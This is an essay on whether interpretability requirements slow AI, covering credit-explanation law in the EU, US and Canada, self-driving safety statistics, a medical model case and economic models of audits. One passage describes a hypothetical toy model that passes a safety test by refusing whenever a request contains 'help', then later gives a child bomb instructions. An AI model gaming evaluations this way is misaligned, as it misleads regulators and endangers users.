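# Whether interpretability requirements slow AI development, and the safety-by-design response

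## What interpretability requirements ask for and what slowing AI could mean

Interpretability requirements are legal, regulatory or contractual duties to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the decisions people make with it, understandable. They matter most where a model helps decide about someone's money, work, health or liberty, as in credit scoring, recruitment, medicine and policing. The European Union, the United States and Canada all have such rules affecting lending, but they differ considerably in what a lender must do. Critics argue that these duties make AI less capable, more expensive or slower to arrive. Supporters reply that developers who plan for understanding from the start lose little and end up with a safer system. Which side is right depends on what the rules require and which kind of slowing the critics mean.

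### One loan refusal, explained three ways

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into outputs. A black box is a model whose workings are too complex or too secret for people to follow. Pavlidis (2024), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, attributes the complexity to how developers build modern systems, which have many layers of connected nodes and internal representations that may not match any feature a human would recognise. Developers choose the design and the training set-up, but the training process sets the parameters, and even the developers sometimes do not understand the result.

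In a hypothetical case, a bank refuses an applicant a loan. She has missed no payments, spends 46 per cent of her income on existing debts and started her job eight months ago.

Suppose the bank uses a short rule list that refuses anyone who missed two or more payments in the past year or whose debt repayments exceed 40 per cent of income, and approves everyone else. The applicant's repayments are over the limit, and a clerk can tell her so. This is an inherently interpretable model, meaning one built so that people can read its working directly. The model itself serves as the explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe it. Additive models, which award points for each characteristic and sum them, are also inherently interpretable.

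Now suppose the bank uses a black box made of several hundred decision trees, which estimates her risk of default at 18 per cent. The average applicant's estimate is 8 per cent, and the bank refuses anyone above 12. A feature-importance method divides the ten-point gap between her estimate and the average among her characteristics. It runs the model on many copies of her application, each with some entries replaced by other people's, and records how much the estimate changes. The result might be seven points for her debts, four for the short time in her job and minus one for her clean payment record. She learns what counted against her, but not how much would have to change for the bank to accept her.

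A counterfactual fills that gap. A program searches for a small change to her application that would turn the refusal into an approval, and finds that she would have got the loan with repayments at 35 per cent of income. She can act on that, but she learns almost nothing about the rest of the model. Another search might find a different change, such as two more years in the job.

Feature-importance scores and counterfactuals are both post hoc explanations, which means a separate method produces them after a black-box model has given its output. They let a bank keep a model it likes, but they can be wrong or misleading about how that model works. Inherently interpretable models also have limits. A list of four hundred rules is hardly easier to follow than a neural network, and a bank may refuse to disclose even a short list.

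### A ladder of duties

Interpretability requirements range from weak to strong. The weakest require a firm to state its reasons for a decision. Stronger ones require it to document the system for the people who use it, and still stronger ones require it to explain the system to a regulator. The strongest allow it to use only models that people can interpret.

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, a lender that refuses consumer credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they may ask for them. Citing its internal policy or a failing credit score is not enough. In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the bureau adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely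 to help. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short.

The bureau also describes ways to pick the reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. This approach suits a points-based scorecard, where every factor has its own score. A black-box model has no such scores, so a lender that uses one needs a post hoc method to supply them, and the accuracy of the notice depends on how faithful that method is to the model.

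The American rule on refusal notices is still in force in December 2026, but with less official guidance than before. The law firm Krieg DeVault quotes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) former position that a lender cannot use as an excuse that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists its 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms and a later circular on the same notices, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawals did not change the underlying regulation, Regulation B. It did change on 21 July 2026, but the three changes that the law firm Cooley sets out in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern unintended discrimination, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not refusal notices.

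The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires more, because a person who faces a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects may demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars argued for years over whether those words created a right to an explanation. According to Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, some scholars read an enforceable right into the text, while others found only a right to learn that an automated system exists and how it works in general.

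In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and the result. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company pleaded trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The court held that a company cannot meet its duty to explain by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, since neither is concise and intelligible, and that the complexity of its system does not release it from that duty.

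The same judgment is lenient about the form of the explanation. The company need not disclose its full algorithm, and for a credit profile the judges thought it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual, which a bank can produce for a black box. The Vienna court's appointed expert wanted CK to see her data, the formula, her value on each factor and the intervals behind those values, which is roughly the information one would request about a scorecard. The model seems to have been a black box more because it was secret than because it was complex, and a rule favouring readable models would not have helped CK if nobody had shown her the model.

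The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains a second right to reasons. Under Article 86, a person whom a decision affects significantly and adversely may ask the deployer (the organisation using the system) for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* stresses that this right also covers decisions with a human in the loop, whereas the GDPR right covers only solely automated ones.

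It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU's "Digital Omnibus on AI", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed much of the Act but not the chapter that contains Article 86. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the general start date of 2 August 2026 also stayed in place. So the article formally applies, but it covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Systems that reach the market before then stay outside the Act's high-risk regime unless their designs later change significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. On that reading, a borrower whom a bank turns down in December 2026 has to rely on the GDPR.

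Article 13 of the AI Act belongs one rung higher, with the duties to document. Providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly, and must supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limitations. Of the provisions discussed here, Article 13 most affects how developers build a system, but it does not bind them yet. The amending regulation postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, which includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

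EU lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national supervisory arrangements, which had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". It is also unclear how much explanation will satisfy Article 13. Pavlidis wrote in 2024 that the exact techniques and requirements were still undetermined. The late standards are supposed to supply technical solutions for compliance.

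Canada's rules for banks and insurers are mainly about explaining models to reviewers and supervisors. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published *Guideline E-23* (2025) in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It will replace a 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines*). OSFI expects each institution to keep an inventory of its models, rate them for risk and have people independent of the developers check them. Those reviewers assess, among other things, whether a model is explainable enough for its intended use. The level of explainability needed may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, other regulations and its possible effect on customers. The guideline does not give borrowers a right to an explanation when they are refused a loan.

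European authorities can also demand more than a borrower can. The July 2026 amendments allow the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, to order operators within its remit to give it access to their systems and explain them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judges ruled that the company must show disputed trade secrets to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

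None of these laws requires firms to use only models that people can read. OSFI tells model owners to consider alternative controls for "black box approaches", and its *Backgrounder* states that the guideline prohibits no modelling approach. A weaker duty can still amount to a ban if a firm cannot meet it with the model it wants. Nannini reports an argument by the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles that a firm may not lawfully deploy a system it cannot explain as the GDPR requires. How often this rules out a model depends on how demanding the required explanation is. If a list of factors satisfies the American regulator and a counterfactual may satisfy a European court, many black boxes should pass. A study of what happens when developers swap a black box for a readable model therefore concerns a stricter requirement than any of these laws yet imposes.

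### Four meanings of "slow"

People who say that interpretability requirements slow AI may mean that a developer's system predicts less well when it uses an interpretable model instead of the best black box. In the loan example, more borrowers would default, or the bank would refuse more people who would have repaid. This loss of accuracy occurs only when a rule or a customer changes which model the bank uses, so a letter with four reasons doesn't make the model less accurate.

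They may mean instead that development costs more or takes longer. Compliance cost is the money and staff time needed to meet a rule, and it can be high even when accuracy does not fall. Canadian institutions asked for three years to prepare, according to the consultation letter for OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, and OSFI settled on a transition of about eighteen months. Published estimates of what the EU's laws cost concern this kind of slowing.

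A third possibility is that interpretability requirements reduce adoption, meaning the use of AI by organisations or individuals rather than its development. But they could also increase it. A hospital may reject a diagnostic tool because the requirements involve too much paperwork, or because its doctors cannot question the tool's advice, which interpretability could help them do. EU lawmakers expect requirements to increase adoption, since one stated aim of the AI Act is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI.

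Finally, interpretability requirements may reduce innovation or change its direction. Fewer firms may start up and fewer products may reach the market. Researchers may also shift from building larger black boxes to improving interpretable models, and a count of new products would show the decline but not this shift. Studies measuring the GDPR's effects mostly concern innovation in this sense, although the GDPR contains much more than a right to an explanation.

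These effects need not occur together. A bank might lose no accuracy, spend an extra year on documentation and then find its loan officers more willing to use the system. The laws above also apply mainly to particular uses, such as lending, so a delay to a credit-scoring product is weak evidence about the pace of research at the companies that build the largest models.

### The objections, and safety by design

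Opponents of interpretability requirements object to the cost, the complexity, and the idea that a system that works well needs explaining. Their concerns about cost include staff time, documentation, and the risk of disclosing valuable algorithms and datasets, which Nannini says companies have strong incentives to keep from competitors.

The objection from complexity is that modern models transform data in ways that do not translate into everyday concepts, so any account simple enough for a borrower will leave out most of what happened. Nannini adds that producing a separate, tailored explanation for every decision may soon become unmanageable. Some scholars in Nannini's review also expect a model to lose accuracy when its makers constrain it to be readable, though the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this. The judges in Luxembourg ruled that complexity is no legal excuse, but a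 good explanation may still be technically impossible.

The remaining objection is that good measured performance is enough to prove a system safe. On this view, called safety in numbers, if a system has done well over enough tests or miles, knowing why is not essential. This view comes up as a current issue in interviews with engineers who work on self-driving cars. People who raise the other two objections, cost and complexity, can still agree that understanding a system would be worthwhile if it took less money or effort, but people who believe in safety in numbers see little value in it.

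Safety by design means treating safety as a design requirement from the start, as a bridge engineer treats load, instead of checking for it or adding it at the end. Under this approach, safety includes understanding why a system acts as it does, so a developer who cannot explain the system's behaviour has not finished designing it.

Legal scholars have proposed a similar approach called "algorithmic accountability by design". In Nannini's account, it consists of impact assessments, outside audits and other safeguards throughout a system's life, and it moves the burden of scrutiny from individuals like CK to expert auditors. The proposal is weaker than safety by design as defined above, because a developer could do all of this and still release a black box.

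In response to objections about cost, supporters of safety by design predict that making a model understandable costs less when developers plan for it than when they add it to a finished product. They also cite occupational safety rules, whose costs employers feared beforehand. This comparison depends on evidence of what those rules actually cost, and it assumes that explaining a model is similar enough to putting a guard on a machine.

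## Is good performance enough? What engineers say and what testing can show

Self-driving cars are the clearest test of the view that good performance statistics are enough to show safety, because their failures can kill people and their developers publish many statistics. Between 2019 and 2021, social scientists on the British research project "Driverless Futures?" interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers in the UK, the US and Europe. They also drew on workshops from 2018 and 2019 in which 150 members of the British public discussed the technology over three weekends.

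Interviewees argued about safety in two ways. Some started from the danger of human driving. They considered a self-driving car safer if it crashed less often than people do, and thought the remaining task was to persuade the public. One leading AI researcher expected the cars to become three, then five, then ten times safer than people, until governments eventually made them compulsory. Other interviewees started from the machine, a heavy robot travelling at speed among pedestrians, and asked how anyone could know it was acceptable. This second group argued for safety by design, and its members were more likely to have worked on hardware or on other systems where failures are dangerous.

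Interviews like these show which arguments engineers find convincing, but not how many engineers accept each argument. The researchers also came up with the two camps themselves, and some interviewees fit neither. One interviewee, an AI researcher, criticised colleagues for building models nobody can interpret, but might have accepted such a model in a car if it passed a test that engineers trusted.

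### Signing off a neural network

One engineer objected to black boxes because somebody in the company has to approve the car and answer for it personally. In this engineer's view, nobody could "sign off a deep neural network" whose decisions they could not explain. The engineer also insisted that anything on the road must be "100% deterministic", meaning that the same situation always produces the same response.

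An AI specialist at a self-driving start-up disagreed, saying that vaccines are not deterministic or transparent either, but people use them because of a "statistical guarantee that they give more value than damage". Another advocate of machine learning said that Microsoft Windows has so many millions of lines of code that nobody can explain everything it does. On this view, engineers should judge software by its test results rather than by whether people can read it. The same interviewee did see one use for explanations, in correcting false press reports after a crash.

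The engineer who wanted determinism was asking for both a model that always gives the same output for the same input and a model that people can understand. A trained network with fixed settings can be deterministic but impossible to understand, while a short rule list that includes a coin toss is easy to understand but not deterministic. Someone who signs off a car needs reason to expect it to behave well in situations nobody has tried. Understanding the model or testing it may provide that reason.

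Another developer explained why testing may not be enough without understanding how the car interprets its surroundings. Nobody can test every combination of road, weather and behaviour, so developers need that understanding to tell whether their tests have "appropriate coverage". For example, a car that recognises pedestrians mainly by the movement of their legs could pass ten thousand tests with people walking and then fail to recognise someone in a wheelchair. An engineer who knew how the car recognised pedestrians would know to test it with wheelchair users. This argument is harder to answer than the one about responsibility because it concerns what a test result means.

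Simulation helps only partly. The AI researcher who might have accepted an uninterpretable car imagined testing it over a billion simulated miles and seeing fewer than ten accidents, but said engineers do not yet have enough confidence in such a test. One reason, according to a safety engineer, is that people who build a simulation have to leave things out and may not find out which omissions mattered until the car is on a real road.

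The engineer who wanted a personal sign-off also predicted, wrongly, that end-to-end driving was a "nice showcase" that would never reach public roads. In end-to-end driving, a single neural network turns data from cameras and other sensors directly into steering and braking. Tesla moved its driver-assistance software to such a network in early 2024, and its customers now use it on ordinary streets. Those customers have to supervise the car and remain responsible for it, so Tesla has partly avoided the question of who signs off. Its robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, are harder to reconcile with the prediction because no customer is driving.

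### How many miles prove a car safe

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving it would take to show that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver.

Suppose a fleet of cars has the same small probability p of causing a death in every mile it drives. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which for very small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). A fleet with no deaths after n miles could therefore still have a true death rate above zero. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is the value of p at which a record of no deaths would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n deaths per mile.

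In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person died, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take roughly 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than people, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars more than five centuries. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one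 would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that before releasing a car, developers cannot show by test-driving alone that it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

When RAND's researchers wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. The project later became a separate company, Waymo. According to Waymo's published safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to RAND's minimum of 275 million miles, but it does not show that the cars have matched human drivers on deaths. The minimum applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

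The evidence on injuries is much better. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Crashes with any injury were 82 per cent lower. Waymo calculated these results itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the underlying data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

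Statistics now give good reason to believe that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on surface streets in five American urban areas. Nobody had to interpret a neural network to establish this, which supports those who argued that performance data can show safety. But most of the evidence arrived after the cars were already carrying passengers. A company that relies on miles driven to prove safety must either wait for those miles to accumulate or collect them on public roads. Any delay from interpretability requirements should therefore be compared with the years it takes to gather enough statistics.

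### What vaccines and drugs have in common with driving

The vaccine comparison is stronger than it first appears, because a randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Researchers randomly assign people to a drug or a placebo. This makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the drug. Doctors used aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained, in 1971, much of how it relieves pain and inflammation.

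A convincing mechanism can even mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Someone who trusts an AI model because its reasoning looks sensible could make the same mistake.

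The interviewee exaggerated in saying that people do not understand vaccines, since immunologists know a good deal about how they work. The comparison also makes the evidence for the cars look stronger than it is because, unlike in a randomised vaccine trial, nobody assigns journeys at random to Waymo or a human driver. Waymo instead compares its cars with human drivers using police records, and adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. These gaps probably do not overturn a result as large as an 80 or 90 per cent reduction, but they would matter for a car that was only slightly better than human drivers.

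A trial also provides evidence about patients like those who took part. Doctors who want to treat children after a trial on adults need some reason to think the result applies to children, and they may need a different dose. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that scientific theory supplies such reasons for drugs and for ordinary cars. Researchers can use pharmacology to decide which patients a trial should include, for example because body weight affects how a dose works. Regulators can infer from physics that a car body which protects passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Deep learning has no comparable theory linking the cases in a test to the cases outside it.

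Their example of the problem is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the regulator's test contains the word "help", and no safe request does, a model could pass by refusing whenever a request contains that word. It could later give a child instructions for a bomb because the child asked without using the word. Similarly, some real models learned to answer yes to any question containing the words "Do you see a", whatever followed.

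If a regulator draws test cases at random from the situations a model will actually meet, the results predict its average performance, even without a theory of how it works. The RAND calculation relies on the same principle. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by Stanovsky and colleagues, therefore goes too far in concluding that nobody can currently know whether any test of a deep learning model, however large, indicates its future behaviour. The prediction does fail when the situations change, or when someone deliberately searches for requests that the test left out. Drug regulators also accept some uncertainty, and the paper acknowledges that approved drugs can have side effects nobody can explain. It proposes human approval in high-risk uses and clear warnings about possible failures in other uses, rather than a ban on black boxes.

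### When the road or the software changes

New roads pose a problem for self-driving cars similar to the one new patients pose for medical AI. One interviewee said that a hundred million miles of driving in the Nevada desert would not help in London. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped.

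On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways, calling its freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three cars had entered an active construction closure on one freeway, and another had tried to get round Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

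Waymo had already restricted its freeway service after similar incidents in May. It made corrections and gradually restored the service from late July, but the department said that its cars continued to enter construction zones. As the developer in the interviews explained, engineers need to know after a failure whether they have fixed its cause or only the examples they tested. The repeated incidents don't show that a readable model would have done better. California found the fault by watching what the cars did, and to have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles on the relevant roads, but the state isn't asking for an explanation.

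Waymo keeps revising its software and vehicles, so the product changes as well as the road. A pill from this year's batch, by contrast, is meant to be identical to the pill in the trial. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's revisions make it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. Waymo answers that its recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers also combine different manufacturers' systems when they study technologies such as automatic braking. Splitting the record by software version would leave too little data in each part to show much. Both points are fair, and frequent software changes do limit the evidence because they leave fewer miles driven on each version.

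The Windows comparison has a similar weakness. A programmer can read any part of Windows, though nobody can read all of it. When it crashes, someone can often trace the fault to particular lines and rewrite them. An engineer whose network overlooks wheelchairs has no such lines to rewrite, and will usually train the network on more examples. That may also change its behaviour in other situations, so the engineer has to repeat the tests. Windows crashes also rarely kill anyone. Participants in the public workshops were used to computer programs failing, but they expected far more of a car.

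Workshop participants also had questions that no one could answer with a crash rate. One woman asked how she could be safe late at night in a driverless car shared with strangers. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, similarly argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. Another participant accepted that people would learn from accidents but did not want their own family to be in those accidents. Several interviewees assumed that the public has no interest in how the cars work. The workshop participants supported the technology only on certain conditions, including clear rules on accountability and new bodies to regulate it.

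### The asthma patients

In driving, people can usually see when something has gone wrong, but in a medical case from the 1990s, good results concealed a fault. Researchers in the United States were building models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, recounted the case with colleagues in 2015.

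Another member of the team had trained a model made of readable rules on the same data, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had treated pneumonia patients with asthma as emergencies, often sending them straight to intensive care, and this care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

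An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Researchers normally test a model on patient records kept out of its training. Those records came from the same hospitals, where asthma patients also got intensive care and survived, so a model that rated them as low risk would have scored well. The harm would have started when hospitals used the model to decide whom to send home, because asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had made them look safe. In terms of the drug comparison, using the model would have changed the population on which researchers had tested it.

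The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried that it had learned other dangerous patterns that no readable rule had exposed. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a modern additive model on pneumonia data. It learned the asthma pattern too, but doctors could see the pattern on a graph and remove it. The model was also about as accurate as the best black-box models they tried, although a result from one dataset doesn't show whether interpretable models are generally less accurate.

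This is a strong example for supporters of interpretability, but the readable models learned the same false lesson as the neural network. Someone with medical knowledge prevented harm by reading the rule and recognising that it was dangerous. A similar fault in a credit model might go unnoticed if nobody who understood borrowers looked at the model, or if the pattern seemed plausible. No hospital ever deployed the network, so the case shows that the researchers caught a danger, but not that interpretability prevented deaths.

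### A readable model in an unsafe system

Roel Dobbe, a systems engineer at Delft University of Technology, disagrees with both camps. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has spent decades studying accidents in aircraft and other automated systems. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system in use, including the people who operate the software, the organisation that employs them and the rules they work under, so no choice about the model alone can secure it. A reliable component can still contribute to an accident, and a system can stay safe when a component fails if someone has planned for it.

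For example, in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency was looking at a phone. American accident investigators gave the employee's conduct as the probable cause, and a more interpretable network would not have made the employee watch the road. The investigators also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little to keep its test drivers attentive.

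Dobbe also gives the example of predictive policing, in which software suggests where crime is likely. Developers can adjust a model until it meets a mathematical standard of fairness. But if officers still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily, those arrests become the data for the next version. An inspector who examined only the model could miss how the bias got in, even if the model was readable.

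A similar gap existed in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Some families lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered from the start what a false accusation would do to a family, and given people a proper way to contest it. Being able to read the risk score might have helped families argue their case, but only if someone had been obliged to consider it.

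Reading the software may also fail to reveal the most serious mistakes. According to Leveson, nearly all serious accidents involving software over about twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The programs did what their designers had specified. This weakens the claim that engineers can make software safe by inspecting it, and equally the claim that passing a test is enough, since a tester who works from the wrong specification will approve the wrong behaviour.

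Dobbe still thinks that whoever controls an automated system needs a working idea of how it behaves, along with a goal with safety limits, a way to act and a way to see what is happening. An operator can get that working idea without examining the model's internals, for instance by learning the conditions in which it fails. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which will require providers to tell users about a system's known limitations, could therefore improve safety even where the model remains a black box. Engineers can also restrict how the system is used. After a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida in 2016, killing the car's driver, investigators found that its vision system could not identify a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe would either make such a situation detectable or prevent people from using the system where the error could be dangerous.

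The evidence for this approach comes mainly from accidents, and neglected warnings are easy to find in hindsight. Dobbe does not compare companies that follow Leveson's methods with similar companies that do not. Even in aviation, the industry best known for its safety culture, Boeing bypassed checks on how the 737 MAX's new engines would affect its automatic controls, and two of the planes later crashed. Dobbe also accepts that AI's flexibility makes the methods hard to apply.

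Self-driving companies already combine the approaches to some extent. Waymo says it decides whether each new version is safe enough to release by using a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It uses crash statistics only afterwards, to check that judgement. Whether this amounts to safety by design depends on how hard the company looks for reasons not to release the car. A safety engineer in the interviews complained that early safety cases included only arguments in the car's favour, and wanted developers to start by assuming that the car will kill someone and then work out how.

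## Economic models of a duty to explain

Economists model how a firm would respond to an interpretability requirement. They specify what each party wants, what it knows and when it acts, then work out each party's best choice. These models can show how a rule might backfire, but they don't measure how often that happens. A rule's effect depends largely on who receives the explanation. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes "audit transparency", which shows regulators how a system works, from "operational transparency", which shows the people the system evaluates.

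### Banning complex models or auditing them

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares two ways to regulate a lender that wants to use a black-box model. The regulator can allow only models simple enough to read in full, or it can allow any model and audit it through a short explanation of how its predictions vary with a handful of the applicants' characteristics.

The regulator needs some control because its aims differ from the lender's. The lender wants the most accurate prediction of who will repay. The regulator may also want similar approval rates across ethnic groups, or may care most about how the loans perform in a recession. Both know the facts about borrowers, but the regulator cannot understand all of the lender's model.

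If the regulator chooses to audit, it moves first by deciding which characteristics the explanation covers and how much weight each must carry. The lender then picks its preferred model among those whose explanations match. If the lender judges accuracy by squared error, it will use the required weights for the characteristics in the explanation and treat all others as it would have anyway.

If the regulator bans complex models, it can dictate the whole model, but that model ignores most of what the lender knows. The audit serves the regulator better if and only if

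min_b average[(L − R − b·A)²] < min_b average[(R − b·S)²]

L is the lender's ideal prediction for an applicant and R is the regulator's. A stands for the characteristics in the explanation, S for those a simple model may use, and b for the weights that make each average as small as possible. The left side measures how much of the disagreement between lender and regulator the explanation leaves out, and the right side measures how much of the regulator's ideal prediction a simple model cannot reproduce. Allowing only simple models is therefore best when the disagreement is harder to summarise than the regulator's ideal prediction.

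For example, suppose a lender knows whether each applicant has missed payments and whether they have a home-equity credit line, which lets them borrow against their house. The four kinds of applicant are equally common. In normal times, a credit line raises the chance of repayment by six percentage points, and the lender scores applicants accordingly. The regulator is planning for a recession, when a credit line lowers that chance by four points.

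| Applicant | Lender's ideal | Regulator's ideal | Simple model (payments only) | Complex model, audit of payments | Complex model, audit of credit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, no credit line | 90 | 90 | 88 | 85 | 90 |
| No missed payments, credit line | 96 | 86 | 88 | 91 | 86 |
| Missed payments, no credit line | 70 | 70 | 68 | 65 | 70 |
| Missed payments, credit line | 76 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 66 |
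| Average squared error for the regulator | 50 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 0 |

An audit of how the model treats missed payments brings the average score down to the right level, but the lender still rewards credit lines. The error is 25, against 4 for the simple model, so the ban is better. If the regulator instead audits how the model treats credit lines, the error disappears and the ban becomes the worse policy. The size of the disagreement also matters. If the regulator thought a credit line was worth four points instead of six, auditing missed payments would leave an error of only 1, while the simple model's would still be 4.

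The audit works this well because the regulator knows where the lender's aims differ from its own. Real regulators may not know this, and they may also struggle to use explanation tools. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) draws on several case studies to argue that the explanation techniques developed in research are often too complex, uncertain or restricted to meet the practical constraints of policy and law.

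In some cases the regulator does not need to intervene. Suppose a hospital buys a screening tool from a vendor whose patients are younger on average, but patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to be ill in either place. A flexible model that predicts correctly for every kind of patient suits both the vendor and the hospital. A simple model must trade accuracy on some kinds of patient for accuracy on others, and the vendor's choice of trade-off may be wrong for the hospital. This result holds only if the vendor's data include every kind of patient the hospital treats, with enough of each to learn from.

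### The test on credit records

Blattner and colleagues tested these policies on about 300,000 files from an American credit bureau, all for people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained their models on 80 per cent of the files and measured the results on the rest. The complex model combined many small decision trees and used 518 variables to predict who would default within two years. The simple models and the explanations used five variables each. An applicant counted as approved if the predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 per cent.

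In the main test, the regulator wanted to narrow the approval gap between minority applicants and everyone else. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses, and no model used that information to score applicants. They compared a general explanation tool, which picks the variables that best predict repayment, with a targeted one, which picks the variables that best distinguish the two groups, such as the average credit limit on a person's cards.

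| Policy | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex model, general explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

The general tool cut the gap from about 4.5 points to 0.9, and the targeted tool almost closed it. The detailed results in Blattner and colleagues' 2023 version show that the regulator's preferred simple model left a gap of 1.0 point. It therefore narrowed the gap by about 3.5 points, nearly as much as the general tool did, although the paper's introduction gives the reduction as only 1.0 point. The simple model's real weakness was accuracy, with a prediction error 22 per cent higher than the unrestricted model's, compared with 10 per cent higher for the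 targeted audit.

The regulator's simple model did slightly better than the targeted audit on another measure of fairness. The two groups' average predicted chances of repayment differed by 3.5 points under the simple model and by 4.0 under the audit.

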